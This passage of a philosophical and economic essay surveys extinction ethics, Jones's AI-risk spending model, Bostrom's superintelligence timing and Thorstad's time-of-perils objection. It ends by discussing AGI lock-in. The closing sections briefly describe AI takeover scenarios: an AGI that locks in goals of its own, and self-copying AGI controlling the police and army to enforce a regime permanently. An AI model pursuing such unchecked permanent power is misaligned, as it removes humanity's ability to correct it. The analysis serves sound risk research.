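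Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a narrower conclusion in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). She uses contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four reasons why causing extinction might be wrong and accepts two of them, that it would cause existing people pain or death and that it would traumatise people psychologically. She rejects the other two. Extinction would prevent millions of people from being born, but people who never exist can't reject a principle. It would also end rational life and civilisation, but the loss of civilisation isn't in itself a complaint that any person can make.

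Her conclusion is about wrongness, so it leaves open whether extinction could be a terrible loss even if causing it wronged no one. Frick and Scheffler ask what we have reason to preserve, so they can disagree with her about how much extinction matters and still agree about whom it wrongs.

We can see the differences by taking away the pain. The table applies each position to three ways in which humanity might end.

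| | Someone kills everyone in their sleep | Someone makes everyone infertile | Everyone freely decides to have no children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict person-affecting view | Very bad, because people lose the rest of their lives | Bad as far as living people are worse off | Not bad, unless living people end up worse off |
| Frick | Also destroys something of final value | Destroys something of final value | Destroys something of final value |
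| Scheffler | Ends what people value, though nobody has time to despair | Very bad for the last generation | Depends on what people still care about |
| Finneron-Burns | Wrong, because people die early | Wrong if it causes trauma or other harm | Not wrong, unless it harms someone |

So on all four positions, killing everyone would be harmful even if it were painless. The positions differ most clearly over extinction that happens because everyone freely decides to have no children. Only Frick's position implies that this is always a loss, and none of the four implies that it would be a loss of 10¹⁴ lives.

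### How much living people should pay

If only living people count, economists can price the risk of AI extinction with the value of a statistical life. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of about $10 million that US agencies use when they decide on safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Few people could pay that at once, but they could spread the payments over the years before the danger arrives.

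His model describes a typical person with income y who spends x of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u(y − x) is the wellbeing from consumption now, δ(x) is the remaining risk of extinction, V is the value of the rest of the person's life and β discounts it because it comes later. Spending more lowers consumption but raises the chance of being alive to enjoy V. The risk itself follows another formula:

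δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Without any spending, the risk is δ₀. However much people spend, they can remove only the fraction φ of it, and α describes how quickly the spending works. Jones uses these inputs:

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of that removable risk eliminated by spending one full year's GDP | 50% | 0% to 99% |
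| Value of a remaining life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Time until the danger arrives | 10 years | 5 to 20 years |

At the baseline values, Jones finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. That would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the starting risk is 0.5%, the best share falls to 8.3%.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs, but zero in a third of them. Leigh's lecture gives a figure above 8% for the baseline, but that is the average over these simulations. The baseline values give a figure nearly twice as high.

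The zeros come from cases in which the risk is low or spending does little to reduce it. Jones's approximate test is to multiply the value of the lives that spending could save, measured in years of GDP, by the effectiveness of the spending over the whole period. If the result is below 1, it is better to spend nothing. At the baseline the result is 0.6 × 0.5 × 10, or 3. If spending is only a fifth as effective, the result falls to 0.6, and the recommended spending falls to zero.

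No one has measured how much extinction risk a dollar of safety work removes. Jones therefore uses very wide ranges, and his 8.1% average depends on treating every value in them as equally likely. He also compares AI with Covid-19, for which the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he says there is little sense that 4% was the right amount. A finance ministry can't use the model to set a budget until someone has a better estimate of how much risk the spending would remove.

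In the model, extinction is like any other risk of death. A 1% chance that AI kills everyone is as bad for the typical person as a disease that is certain to kill one person in a hundred at random, because each gives that person a 1% chance of dying. Jones (2025) makes the same point in a set of slides, writing of cancer and AI that it is "just total risk that matters". When he adds some concern for one future generation the size of today's population, the stakes triple and the recommended spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. It less than doubles because by then most of the risk that spending can remove is already gone.

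### When waiting also kills people

The same reasoning can favour taking risks. In his slides, Jones also describes an earlier exercise in which AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a one-time chance of killing everyone. People who mind risk very little would accept a 33% chance of extinction for this growth, while more cautious people would accept 2% or less, because extra consumption is worth less to people who are already rich. But if the growth also cured enough diseases to halve mortality, even the cautious people would accept about 25%, because they would be exchanging one risk of death for another.

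Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this much further. He says that building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for someone who will otherwise die. He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, it might keep their bodies as healthy as those of 20-year-olds, and at the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds they would live about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, launching it raises life expectancy when:

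(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. That limit sounds absurdly high, mostly because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. If it added the full amount but we discounted later years at 3% a year, the limit would be about 44%, because most of the extra centuries would count for very little.

That comparison is between launching now and never launching, but waiting might make the launch safer. Bostrom therefore adds safety progress, discounting, better quality of life and an aversion to gambling with one's life. In many versions of the comparison, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it fully, because researchers can learn most about safety once they have the system to study. When the initial risk is very high and safety work makes almost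 no progress, the best plan is never to launch.

Bostrom has given very different estimates of how long a launch is worth delaying, but they don't conflict, because they count different people. If only people alive today count, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million people in expectation. About 170,000 people die every day, so if a successful launch would prevent all those deaths, the deaths during a delay cancel that gain after about 470 days. When Bostrom counted all future people in 2003, the same reduction was worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

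The old and the seriously ill have less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks they should usually prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy. Giving extra weight to the worst off tends to shorten the delay further. But Bostrom notes that an old person may want a later date for a grandchild's sake, and that people may also care about future generations. If Scheffler is right, many people do care about them, and a calculation of life-years leaves out something that living people want very much.

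Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly an argument for rushing, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says in the paper that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and an online version adds that other important factors would affect which date was best overall. The argument still makes it harder to defend a long pause purely for the sake of people alive today, because some of them would die during it.

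### What remains of "different in kind"

If we leave out the value of future lives, extinction is no longer a far larger loss than a catastrophe that kills almost everyone. Frick can say that the loss still jumps when the last people die, because only extinction destroys humanity itself. But that would be a different sort of loss, and we would need another way to decide how much it matters.

Extinction is still permanent on a strict person-affecting view, but its permanence adds little to how bad it is, because every death is permanent for the person who dies and nobody would exist afterwards for whom the absence of people was bad. Permanence matters more to Frick and Scheffler, who want something irreplaceable to continue.

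If only the interests of living people count, preventing extinction does not take priority over everything else. Jones weighs it against what those people could otherwise consume, and Bostrom weighs it against the other things that will kill them. Frick and Scheffler give further reasons to prevent extinction, but neither shows that those reasons always outweigh competing ones.

This view weakens the point about foresight least. We can be confident that killing everyone would be bad for nearly all of them, and we don't have to know what the year 3000 would have been like, because who lives then depends on what we do now, so those people don't count. This answers much of the second person's doubt about whether survival would turn out well. But we can be just as confident that a pandemic killing half the world would be bad for its victims, so on a person-affecting view foresight doesn't set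 extinction apart from other disasters.

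## Whether preventing extinction has lasting effects

People who count future lives have to ask how long the good done by preventing extinction would last. Suppose a space agency deflects an asteroid that would have killed everyone in 2090. The deflection adds a million years of human history if humanity survives that long afterwards, but only sixty years if an engineered virus kills everyone in 2150.

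An action's persistence is how long its effects last before later events cancel them. Many philosophers think the foreseeable effects of most actions fade, and some of them think extinction is the exception because it is irreversible. If so, preventing it would make a difference for as long as humanity lasts.

### Why most foreseeable effects fade

Suppose a country makes its judges independent of the government. Ten years later, its courts are probably fairer than they would otherwise have been. But over several centuries, a coup might abolish the reform, or a later government might have introduced it anyway. Either way, the original decision would no longer make a difference. If there is a 10% chance of this every decade, the chance that the decision still matters is 35% after a century and 0.5% after five centuries.

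The general claim, which Greaves and MacAskill call the washing-out hypothesis, is that the expected difference between two actions shrinks with time, fast enough that near-term effects usually matter most. The hypothesis is about what we can expect in advance. The actual effects of the reform may keep growing, like those of the school-leaving law, but in ways nobody can foresee. Greaves and MacAskill accept the hypothesis for some decisions but not all.

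In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney gives several reasons to take the hypothesis seriously. Experts on politics and economics often forecast badly, in some contexts hardly better than chance, and forecasts get worse the further ahead they look. Tiny differences in a complex system can grow into huge ones. It is also hard to find anyone in history who correctly predicted the effects of their actions centuries later. But the forecasting evidence covers decades at most, and Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts that look more than a century ahead.

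Some differences do last. Tarsney points out that if he buries a corrosion-resistant object deep underground, it will probably still be there in a million years, and it would not have been there without him. But the object doesn't matter to anyone, and it's much harder to find a difference that is both lasting and important.

### A state that nobody leaves

Greaves and MacAskill describe a kind of action whose effects would not fade over time. They call a state of the world persistent if we should expect the world, once in it, to stay there for an extremely long time. Suppose there are two such states, one much better than the other, and the world is in neither yet but may soon settle into one. If we can make the better state more likely, later events will probably not undo the difference.

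Greaves and MacAskill call humanity's non-existence "a persistent state par excellence", because humans have almost no chance of evolving again. But preventing extinction has lasting effects only if humanity's existence is persistent too. A doctor who cures a patient of pneumonia achieves little if the patient would die of cancer the next week, even though death is permanent. Greaves and MacAskill's estimates of how long humanity will last rely partly on the record of our own and other species, from which we can learn little about the risks from nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or AI.

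An example from Greaves and MacAskill shows how much the value of preventing extinction depends on how long humanity would then survive. In 1996 NASA began the Spaceguard Survey, a search for asteroids that might hit the Earth. By 2012 it had spent $71 million and tracked over 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that every $100 reduced the risk of extinction by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. If 10¹⁴ people are still to come, that saves 0.05 lives in expectation, twice as many as $100 spent on malaria nets. But that assumes humanity will last a million years. If something unrelated to asteroids will end humanity in 10,000 years, the figure falls to 0.0005 lives, and the nets save fifty times as many.

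### How much persistence the argument needs

Tarsney tries to work out how long the effect has to last. He imagines a philanthropist who can spend $1 million on public health in poor countries or on reducing existential risk. Using figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell, he assumes the health spending is worth 10,000 years of healthy life, and he uses that as his unit of value.

The other grant helps only if it raises the chance that an intelligent civilisation still exists a thousand years from now. Tarsney uses a deliberately low estimate. He assumes that if everyone worked on nothing else for those thousand years, they would raise the chance by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of the total hours, so its proportional share of the increase in probability is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

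After those thousand years, what Tarsney calls "exogenous nullifying events" can cancel the difference. A negative event destroys the civilisation that the grant helped to save, for example through a war or a virus. If humans had gone extinct, they would never return, but a positive event could still bring another civilisation, either because another intelligent species evolves on Earth or because settlers arrive from elsewhere in the universe.

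If these events happen at a constant rate r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). If people never leave the Earth, the value of the grant is:

Value of the grant = p × v_e × ∫ e^(−rt) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

Here p is the 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ change in probability, v_e is the value of a year of civilisation on Earth, and T is the date when the Earth becomes uninhabitable, which Tarsney puts at 500 million years. At 6 billion years of healthy life every year, v_e is 600,000 units. Unless r is extremely small, the integral is close to 1/r, the average wait for the first nullifying event. The grant is then worth about 0.000000012/r, which is more than the health spending is worth only if r is below about 0.000000012 a year, an average wait of more than 80 million years. Tarsney considers this extremely demanding, and thinks the chance that another intelligent species evolves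 on Earth may exceed that limit on r by itself.

In another version of the model, people start settling the stars a thousand years from now. They spread at a tenth of the speed of light, and the average star supports 300 million of them. The region they occupy is a growing sphere whose volume increases with the cube of time, so most of the value comes late and nullifying events matter far more. Over part of the range, making these events ten times rarer makes the grant 10,000 times as valuable. The table compares the two versions, and the grant is better than the health spending wherever the grant's value is above 1.

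| Nullifying events per year | Average wait | Value if people stay on Earth | Value if people settle the stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |

With space settlement, the grant is the better option if r is below about 0.000135 a year, or roughly 1.3% a century. Without space settlement, less cautious inputs raise the limit on r to 0.6% a year, if $1 million lowers the risk by one in ten billion and future civilisation in the Solar System is worth 100 times as much a year as today's.

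Tarsney thinks it's a mistake to settle on one value of r, because nobody knows it. Someone might think that space settlement has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening and that, if it does, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that nullifying events are as rare as 10⁻⁶ a year. That possibility alone makes the grant worth at least 47 units. But the probability that the grant makes a difference in this way is only about 2 × 10⁻²⁰, which brings back the problem of fanaticism. Tarsney concludes that the case for focusing on the far future holds if we are willing to act on such small probabilities, but may not otherwise. He adds that the probabilities need not be so small if we are more optimistic about space settlement and what the grant can achieve.

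He also suspects that preventing extinction has longer-lasting effects than reforming institutions or values, since later generations can undo a reform or achieve it without us. This supports treating extinction as an exception, though in his model the difference is only one of degree, because both effects fade and the effect of a reform fades faster.

### Thorstad's objection

People who most want to prevent extinction often think the risk is high. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that high risk makes preventing extinction less valuable than they believe, because the risk also shortens the future they would be saving.

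He starts from a simple model of Ord's. Every century that humanity survives has the same value v. The risk of extinction is r in every century, and nothing after extinction has any value. Humanity gets through one century with probability 1 − r, through two with probability (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is:

V = v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …]

To add up the series, call the part in square brackets S. Each term is (1 − r) times the one before it, so S = (1 − r) + (1 − r)S. Rearranging gives rS = 1 − r, and therefore:

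V = v(1 − r)/r

The whole future is worth 0.8v/0.2, or 4v, if the risk is 20% a century, and 999v if the risk is 0.1% a century.

Now suppose we reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave later risks alone. The chance of getting through this century rises by fr. If humanity does get through, it gains this century's v and then has the same prospects as before, worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these are worth v/r, so:

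Gain = fr × v/r = fv

At a 20% risk per century, removing this century's risk entirely (f = 1) raises the value of the future from 4v to 5v. We would be certain to survive this century, but the next century would still carry a 20% risk.

The formula doesn't depend on the level of risk. A higher risk makes it more likely that humanity needs saving, but it reduces the value of what we save in the same proportion. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is therefore worth exactly as much as halving it from 2% to 1%. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth less when the risk is higher. The gain is 0.05v when the risk starts at 20% and 0.5v when it starts at 2%.

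In the earlier example, spending $1 billion on AI safety saved 4,000 times as many lives in expectation as spending it on malaria nets. If each century contains 10 billion lives and extinction risk stays at 20% per century, the AI project saves only 500,000 lives in expectation, about twice as many as the nets. The project's assumed 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing extinction could easily be wrong by more than a factor of two.

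Thorstad then tries several changes that might restore the enormous numbers. Later centuries could be more valuable than this one, for instance because more people will be alive. The table shows how much we would gain by removing this century's risk under different assumptions about how value grows.

| Value of the nth century | Gain if the risk is 20% a century | Gain if the risk is 0.2% a century |
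|---|---|---|
| v | v | v |
| n × v | 5v | 500v |
| n² × v | 45v | about 500,000v |

Growth helps much less when the risk is high, because humanity will probably not survive to the centuries that contain most of the value. With cubic growth, as in space settlement, the gain at a 20% risk is 605v. But Thorstad warns that growth would have to start soon, and that demographers expect the population to shrink eventually.

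We might also reduce the risk in later centuries, perhaps by founding an institution that monitors threats. But reducing the risk from 20% to 18% in every century gains only five-ninths of v. Reducing it to 2% in every century would gain 45v, though no known policy could do that.

Thorstad disputes the claim that preventing extinction is astronomically valuable. He isn't saying that extinction would be a small loss, since v in this model is the value of everyone who lives in a century. He also accepts that some safety work may be worth its cost for the sake of people alive today.

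### If the danger is temporary

The best reply, as Thorstad himself says, is that the risk may be high now but will soon fall. He calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Sagan imagined that many civilisations discover how to destroy themselves, and that some learn to control that power while others die out.

Call this century's risk r₁ and the risk in every later century r₂. If humanity gets through this century, the future is worth v/r₂, for the same reason that it was worth v/r before. So:

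V = (1 − r₁) × v/r₂

Gain from removing this century's risk = r₁ × v/r₂

If extinction risk is 20% this century (r₁ = 0.2) and 0.1% in each later century (r₂ = 0.001), the future is worth 800v, and removing this century's risk adds 200v. The $1 billion AI project would then save 100 million lives in expectation. If the risk stayed at 20% in every century, removing this century's risk would add only v.

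The danger has to end soon, though. If the risk stays at 20% per century for several centuries, humanity will probably die out before reaching safety, whatever we do now. The next table uses Thorstad's formula to show what we gain by removing this century's risk.

| Centuries of danger, including this one | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20v | 200v | 2,000v |
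| 2 | 16v | 160v | 1,600v |
| 5 | 8.8v | 83v | 820v |
| 10 | 3.6v | 28v | 269v |
| 20 | 1.3v | 3.9v | 30v |
| 50 | 1.0v | 1.0v | 1.0v |

Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying each day. One faces this risk for a weekend and can then expect a long and happy life, so it makes sense for her to spend a lot on protection. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die before the year is over, so he may do better to enjoy the days he has.

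### What could make the risk fall

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares humanity to a young person who still has to learn patience, prudence and other virtues. Thorstad replies that they don't explain why this should happen soon, or how it would reduce the risk a hundredfold or more. He takes unity as an example. If a government that cares only about its own 5% of the world's population came to care about everyone, it would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. That would be a big improvement, but much less than the argument needs.

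Leopold Aschenbrenner has made an economic argument that Thorstad thinks is among the best. As people get richer, extra consumption does less for them and they have more to lose, so they should move workers and research from producing goods to producing safety. In his model, the risk at any time is:

δ = constant × C^ε × H^(−β)

Here C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of the safety sector, and ε and β describe how strongly each affects the risk. Aschenbrenner shows that under a range of conditions, a society that divides its resources optimally will eventually drive the risk towards zero.

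Thorstad doubts that this fits the dangers people fear most. The risks from AI and engineered viruses grow with technology, not with consumption. Safety research can itself be dangerous, since a machine that pushes asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. And countries probably won't divide their resources in the best way, because each pays for all of its own safety work but gets only part of the benefit.

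Another hope is that people will settle other planets, so that no single disaster can kill everyone. Thorstad agrees that this would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts the total natural risk this century at only one in 10,000, and a few colonists on Mars could hardly stop a superintelligent AI that controlled the Earth. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but building them will take thousands of years.

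None of this proves that the danger will last. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, called the hypothesis that the danger is temporary "probably false", whereas *High risk, low reward* concludes only that the arguments for it are inconclusive. This change matters because even a modest chance that the hypothesis is true can restore much of the value of preventing extinction.

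### AI as a source of lasting safety

Thorstad mentions in a footnote that AI itself might end the dangerous period, for example if one system governed the world and controlled every other risk. He leaves this aside because it raises too many questions for one paper. This is probably the most important possibility for people who worry mainly about AI.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses this question using the Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change that used an assumed 0.1% chance of extinction every year. At that rate, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. According to the post, the 100-year figure is plausible, but the 10,000-year figure is much too low because nobody knows that the risk will stay constant.

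The post borrows the philosopher Owen Cotton-Barratt's distinction between a "state risk" such as nuclear war, which we face for as long as the weapons exist, and a "transition risk", which we face once. Superintelligent AI may be a transition risk. If it arrives and we survive, most of the danger from it may be over, and if nobody can build it, it was never a danger. Counting the risk again every century therefore exaggerates the chance that AI eventually kills us.

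Surviving one transition isn't enough, though. Suppose AI accounts for half of the 20% risk this century and none afterwards, so that later risk is about 10% a century. Removing all of this century's risk then gains 0.2v/0.1, or 2v. The gain comes near 200v only if something also suppresses almost every other danger and keeps them suppressed. The post suggests that a well-meaning AI with a permanent advantage over all its competitors might do this, as might space settlement or some unforeseen development. It puts the chance that something will secure our long-term survival at 5% or 10%.

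If there is a 5% chance of lasting safety, meaning a later risk of 0.1% a century, and the risk otherwise stays at 20%, removing this century's risk is worth about 11v (0.05 × 200v + 0.95 × v). With a 10% chance, it is worth about 21v. If lasting safety meant a later risk of one in a million per century, a 5% chance would make it worth about 10,000v. These results don't depend on the tiny probabilities that trouble Tarsney. But when a reader asked why the chance of lasting safety wasn't 0.5% or 50%, the post's author answered that it was a subjective judgement. At 0.5%, with a later risk of 0.1% a century, the gain is only about 2v.

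The post also says that even a constant risk might be much lower than Stern assumed. A lower rate would make the future longer, but the gain from removing all of this century's risk would still be v, as it is at any constant rate. The reply to Thorstad therefore works only if there is a real chance that the risk will fall.

The post's claim that most existential risks would leave survivors is stronger. Thorstad assumes that every existential catastrophe is an extinction, but estimates like Ord's also include other catastrophes. Humans might survive for a very long time after a nuclear war that destroyed civilisation, so the chance that they will still exist in a thousand years may be higher than these estimates suggest.

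An AI that kept humanity safe for thousands of centuries would need power that nobody could take away. Greaves and MacAskill think an AI in control of the world could last as long as civilisation does, because it could copy itself, watch everyone and never grow old. They describe this mainly as a danger, since a dictator could build such a system to keep his ideology in force after his death. If we rely on an AI like this to prevent extinction over the long run, it could also make a bad society permanent.

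## Other outcomes that could also be permanent

Extinction might not be the only permanent loss, because an AI could keep a bad society in place for as long as humanity lasts. People who want to help the far future might therefore do as much good by making a lasting society somewhat better as by making extinction somewhat less likely.

Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, which he defines as any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Following the rule includes trying to prevent a permanent tyranny that would destroy most of the future's value, since that is also an existential catastrophe. But the rule gives no weight to smaller permanent losses, such as a society that is 10% worse than it could have been for as long as it lasts.

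### When lowering the risk makes the future worse

*Beyond Existential Risk* tests Maxipok on an imaginary choice. Small terrorist groups have learned to make bioweapons that could kill everyone, and governments are deciding whether to form a strong world government. If they do, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to zero. But the new government would reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently tighten authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later date.

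The formula given earlier splits an action's gain into two parts. MacAskill and Assadi call the gain from changing the risk "existential impact" and the gain from changing how the future goes if humanity survives "trajectory impact".

Suppose bioterrorism is the only danger. Without a world government (the baseline b), humanity survives with probability 0.99, and its future is then worth K. With a world government (the action x), survival is certain, but the future is worth only 0.95K.

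Existential impact = (P_x − P_b) × K_b = (1 − 0.99) × K = 0.01K

Trajectory impact = P_x × (K_x − K_b) = 1 × (0.95K − K) = −0.05K

Net change = −0.04K

Someone who follows Maxipok considers only the existential impact, so they support the world government even though it does five times as much harm as good. But forming it would be the better choice if the risk of extinction were above 5%, or if the world government made the future less than 1% worse.

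One invented case can't refute a rule of thumb, which only has to work most of the time. MacAskill and Assadi therefore argue against the more precise claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the far future, any action that is nearly the best overall is also close to the best at reducing existential risk. For instance, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible impact would have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. A rule of thumb doesn't require a claim this strong, so Bostrom could give it up and still recommend Maxipok as a guide for most people.

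### Very good or nearly worthless

Bostrom wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. In their version, almost every possible future is either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and we can't produce a future in between.

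If Dichotomy is true, Maxipok is good advice. Suppose every bad future is worth between 0 and 1 and every good one between 95 and 100. Moving from a bad future to a good one gains at least 94, while improving a good future gains at most 5. Trajectory impact would then hardly matter, provided we can change the chance of catastrophe at all.

The assumption looks doubtful at first, because a dictator who ruled forever could make the world anything from hell to paradise, depending on what they wanted. MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons to accept the assumption anyway.

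**Surviving societies might all improve until they are nearly ideal.** Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time, much as a planet's gravity captures objects that come close enough while others escape. On this view, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of what is possible would eventually achieve perhaps 90%.

One argument is that if future people are vastly richer than we are, they might spend most of the universe's resources on doing good, even if they care about it only weakly. Imagine someone whose satisfaction is ln(x) + y/1,000,000, where x is the number of dollars she spends on herself and y is the number she spends on doing good. Each extra dollar on herself adds 1/x, which shrinks as x grows, but each dollar on doing good always adds one millionth. She therefore spends her first million on herself and everything after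 that on doing good. With a billion dollars, she would give away 99.9%, although she cares very little about morality.

But people might wish for the wrong thing. MacAskill and Assadi point out that people could spend their fortunes on endless temples to a favourite god. Some selfish desires also have no limit. Someone may want to collect as many star systems as possible, and if many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

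**A nearly ideal future might be easy to reach.** Imagine a hundred billion happy people living in peace and freedom on an unspoiled Earth, with hardly any suffering among animals. Most of us would find it hard to believe that another future could be a thousand times better. Some theories agree, because they put an upper limit on value:

V = f(total wellbeing)

Here f is a curve that keeps rising but flattens out below a ceiling, such as tanh, which has a ceiling of 1. Tanh gives a world with 2 units of wellbeing a value of 0.96, so multiplying that wellbeing by ten adds less than 0.04. If most surviving societies would get close to the ceiling, survival is nearly all that matters.

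However, the ceiling has to be in the right place. If it is too high, many surviving societies will fall well short of it. If it is so low that we have nearly reached it, the future holds little extra value and there is no longer a strong reason to focus on it. And if the universe already contains a great deal of wellbeing elsewhere, our whole future covers only a tiny, almost straight stretch of the curve, so each addition to wellbeing would be worth almost as much as the one before.

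A worse problem is that suffering doesn't seem to have a matching limit. Ten solar systems full of beings in agony seem roughly ten times as bad as one. There are about 10²² star systems within reach, so the worst future could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a one in 10²² chance of that worst future would then outweigh all the good we could hope for. Survival would have a negative expected value, so this reasoning would not support Maxipok.

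**The best uses of resources might be vastly better than all the others.** MacAskill and Assadi use the word "valorium" for whatever produces the most value from a given amount of matter and energy. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be a computer designed to feel as much pleasure as possible. A civilisation that makes valorium would have an enormously good future. If ordinary good uses produce less than a thousandth as much value, the future of any civilisation that doesn't make it would be nearly worthless by comparison.

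They reject a quick argument for this, that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless. Almost none of them is a working car either, yet General Motors makes working cars. The answer depends on how good the likely uses of resources are, and the evidence on this is limited. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. In one survey, over half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. On the other hand, perceived brightness and loudness rise much more slowly than the light or sound itself, and pleasure may do the same.

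A thought experiment also counts against a very large gap. Suppose you must choose between ten years that are all as good as the best moments of your life and a gamble. The gamble gives you a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible for any being, and otherwise ten years that are neither good nor bad. If the best possible experience were more than a thousand times better than your best moments, you should gamble. Few people would want to, but perhaps we can't imagine what we would be turning down. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided whether valorium would be that much better.

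### Divided resources and uncertainty

Dichotomy doesn't follow even if valorium is a thousand times better than anything else, because different groups may control different parts of space. If people who make valorium own 30% of the stars and everyone else produces almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 30% of the maximum. Raising their share to 31% would be an enormous gain, but it wouldn't prevent an existential catastrophe. People can also divide their budgets between morality and self-interest.

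This argument works best when a few large groups divide the universe. With millions of groups, the good and bad ones might average out, so that nearly every future without extinction has about the same total value. Surviving until the division would then matter most, which is close to the Maxipok principle.

MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is that nobody knows enough to be confident in Dichotomy. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that Dichotomy is true and a 50% chance that surviving futures are spread evenly from worthless to wonderful. You should then give a substantial chance to a future somewhere in between.

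They admit that this argument is too quick. If much more is at stake when Dichotomy is true, perhaps we should act as if it were true, even if it's unlikely. But the same reasoning favours ever more extreme theories. The table uses invented probabilities for how much better the best use of resources is than an ordinary one.

| How many times better | Probability | Probability × size |
|---|---|---|
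| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 9% | 90 |
| 100,000 | 0.9% | 900 |
| 10 billion | 0.09% | 9 million |

The least likely theory matters most, and we could always add a more extreme one. This is the problem of fanaticism again, with moral theories in place of lottery tickets. The argument also depends on a common scale for comparing value across moral theories, and philosophers disagree about whether one exists. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that uncertainty weakens Dichotomy more than it supports it, which seems right for anyone who won't base every decision on the most extreme theory.

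### How a society could become permanent

Differences between better and worse societies matter for the very long run only if they last. Empires and religions have risen and fallen for thousands of years, which suggests they may not. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. Societies have kept changing partly because rulers die, can't fully choose their successors' values, and face foreign enemies and new inventions. He thinks advanced technology could remove all of these causes.

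Lock-in happens when society enters a state that is extremely unlikely ever to end. A dictator who could hand back power but never will has locked in the dictatorship. Because details can still change, *AGI and Lock-In*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, defines the term by what we can predict. A feature of society becomes locked in when its long-run future, which had been very uncertain, is suddenly limited to far fewer possibilities.

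Their main example involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can. In it, a government with unrivalled military power wants its constitution to last forever.

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI control of the police and the army, or fills both with robots that obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI.
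3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident or rebellion can destroy them all.
4. As the working copies learn and change, it checks them against the original. MacAskill compares this to a court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

Finnveden and colleagues think institutions built on AGI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. This assumes someone has learned to give an AGI exactly the goal they intended. If nobody has, the AI may lock in goals of its own. An AGI would also keep learning about the world, and after a million years it might apply a word like "liberty" in ways its designers would not recognise.

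Settling space could also make early decisions permanent. An attacker would have to cross light years and hit targets that are hard to locate, while defenders could hide behind clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. If star systems are that easy to defend, whoever gets them first can keep them. If groups were allowed to own whatever they reached first, the most powerful groups at the time would own most of the universe from then on, and an auction would favour the richest. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* adds that a country could grow to dominate the others without fighting if it seized the unclaimed resources of our solar system, which could provide a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

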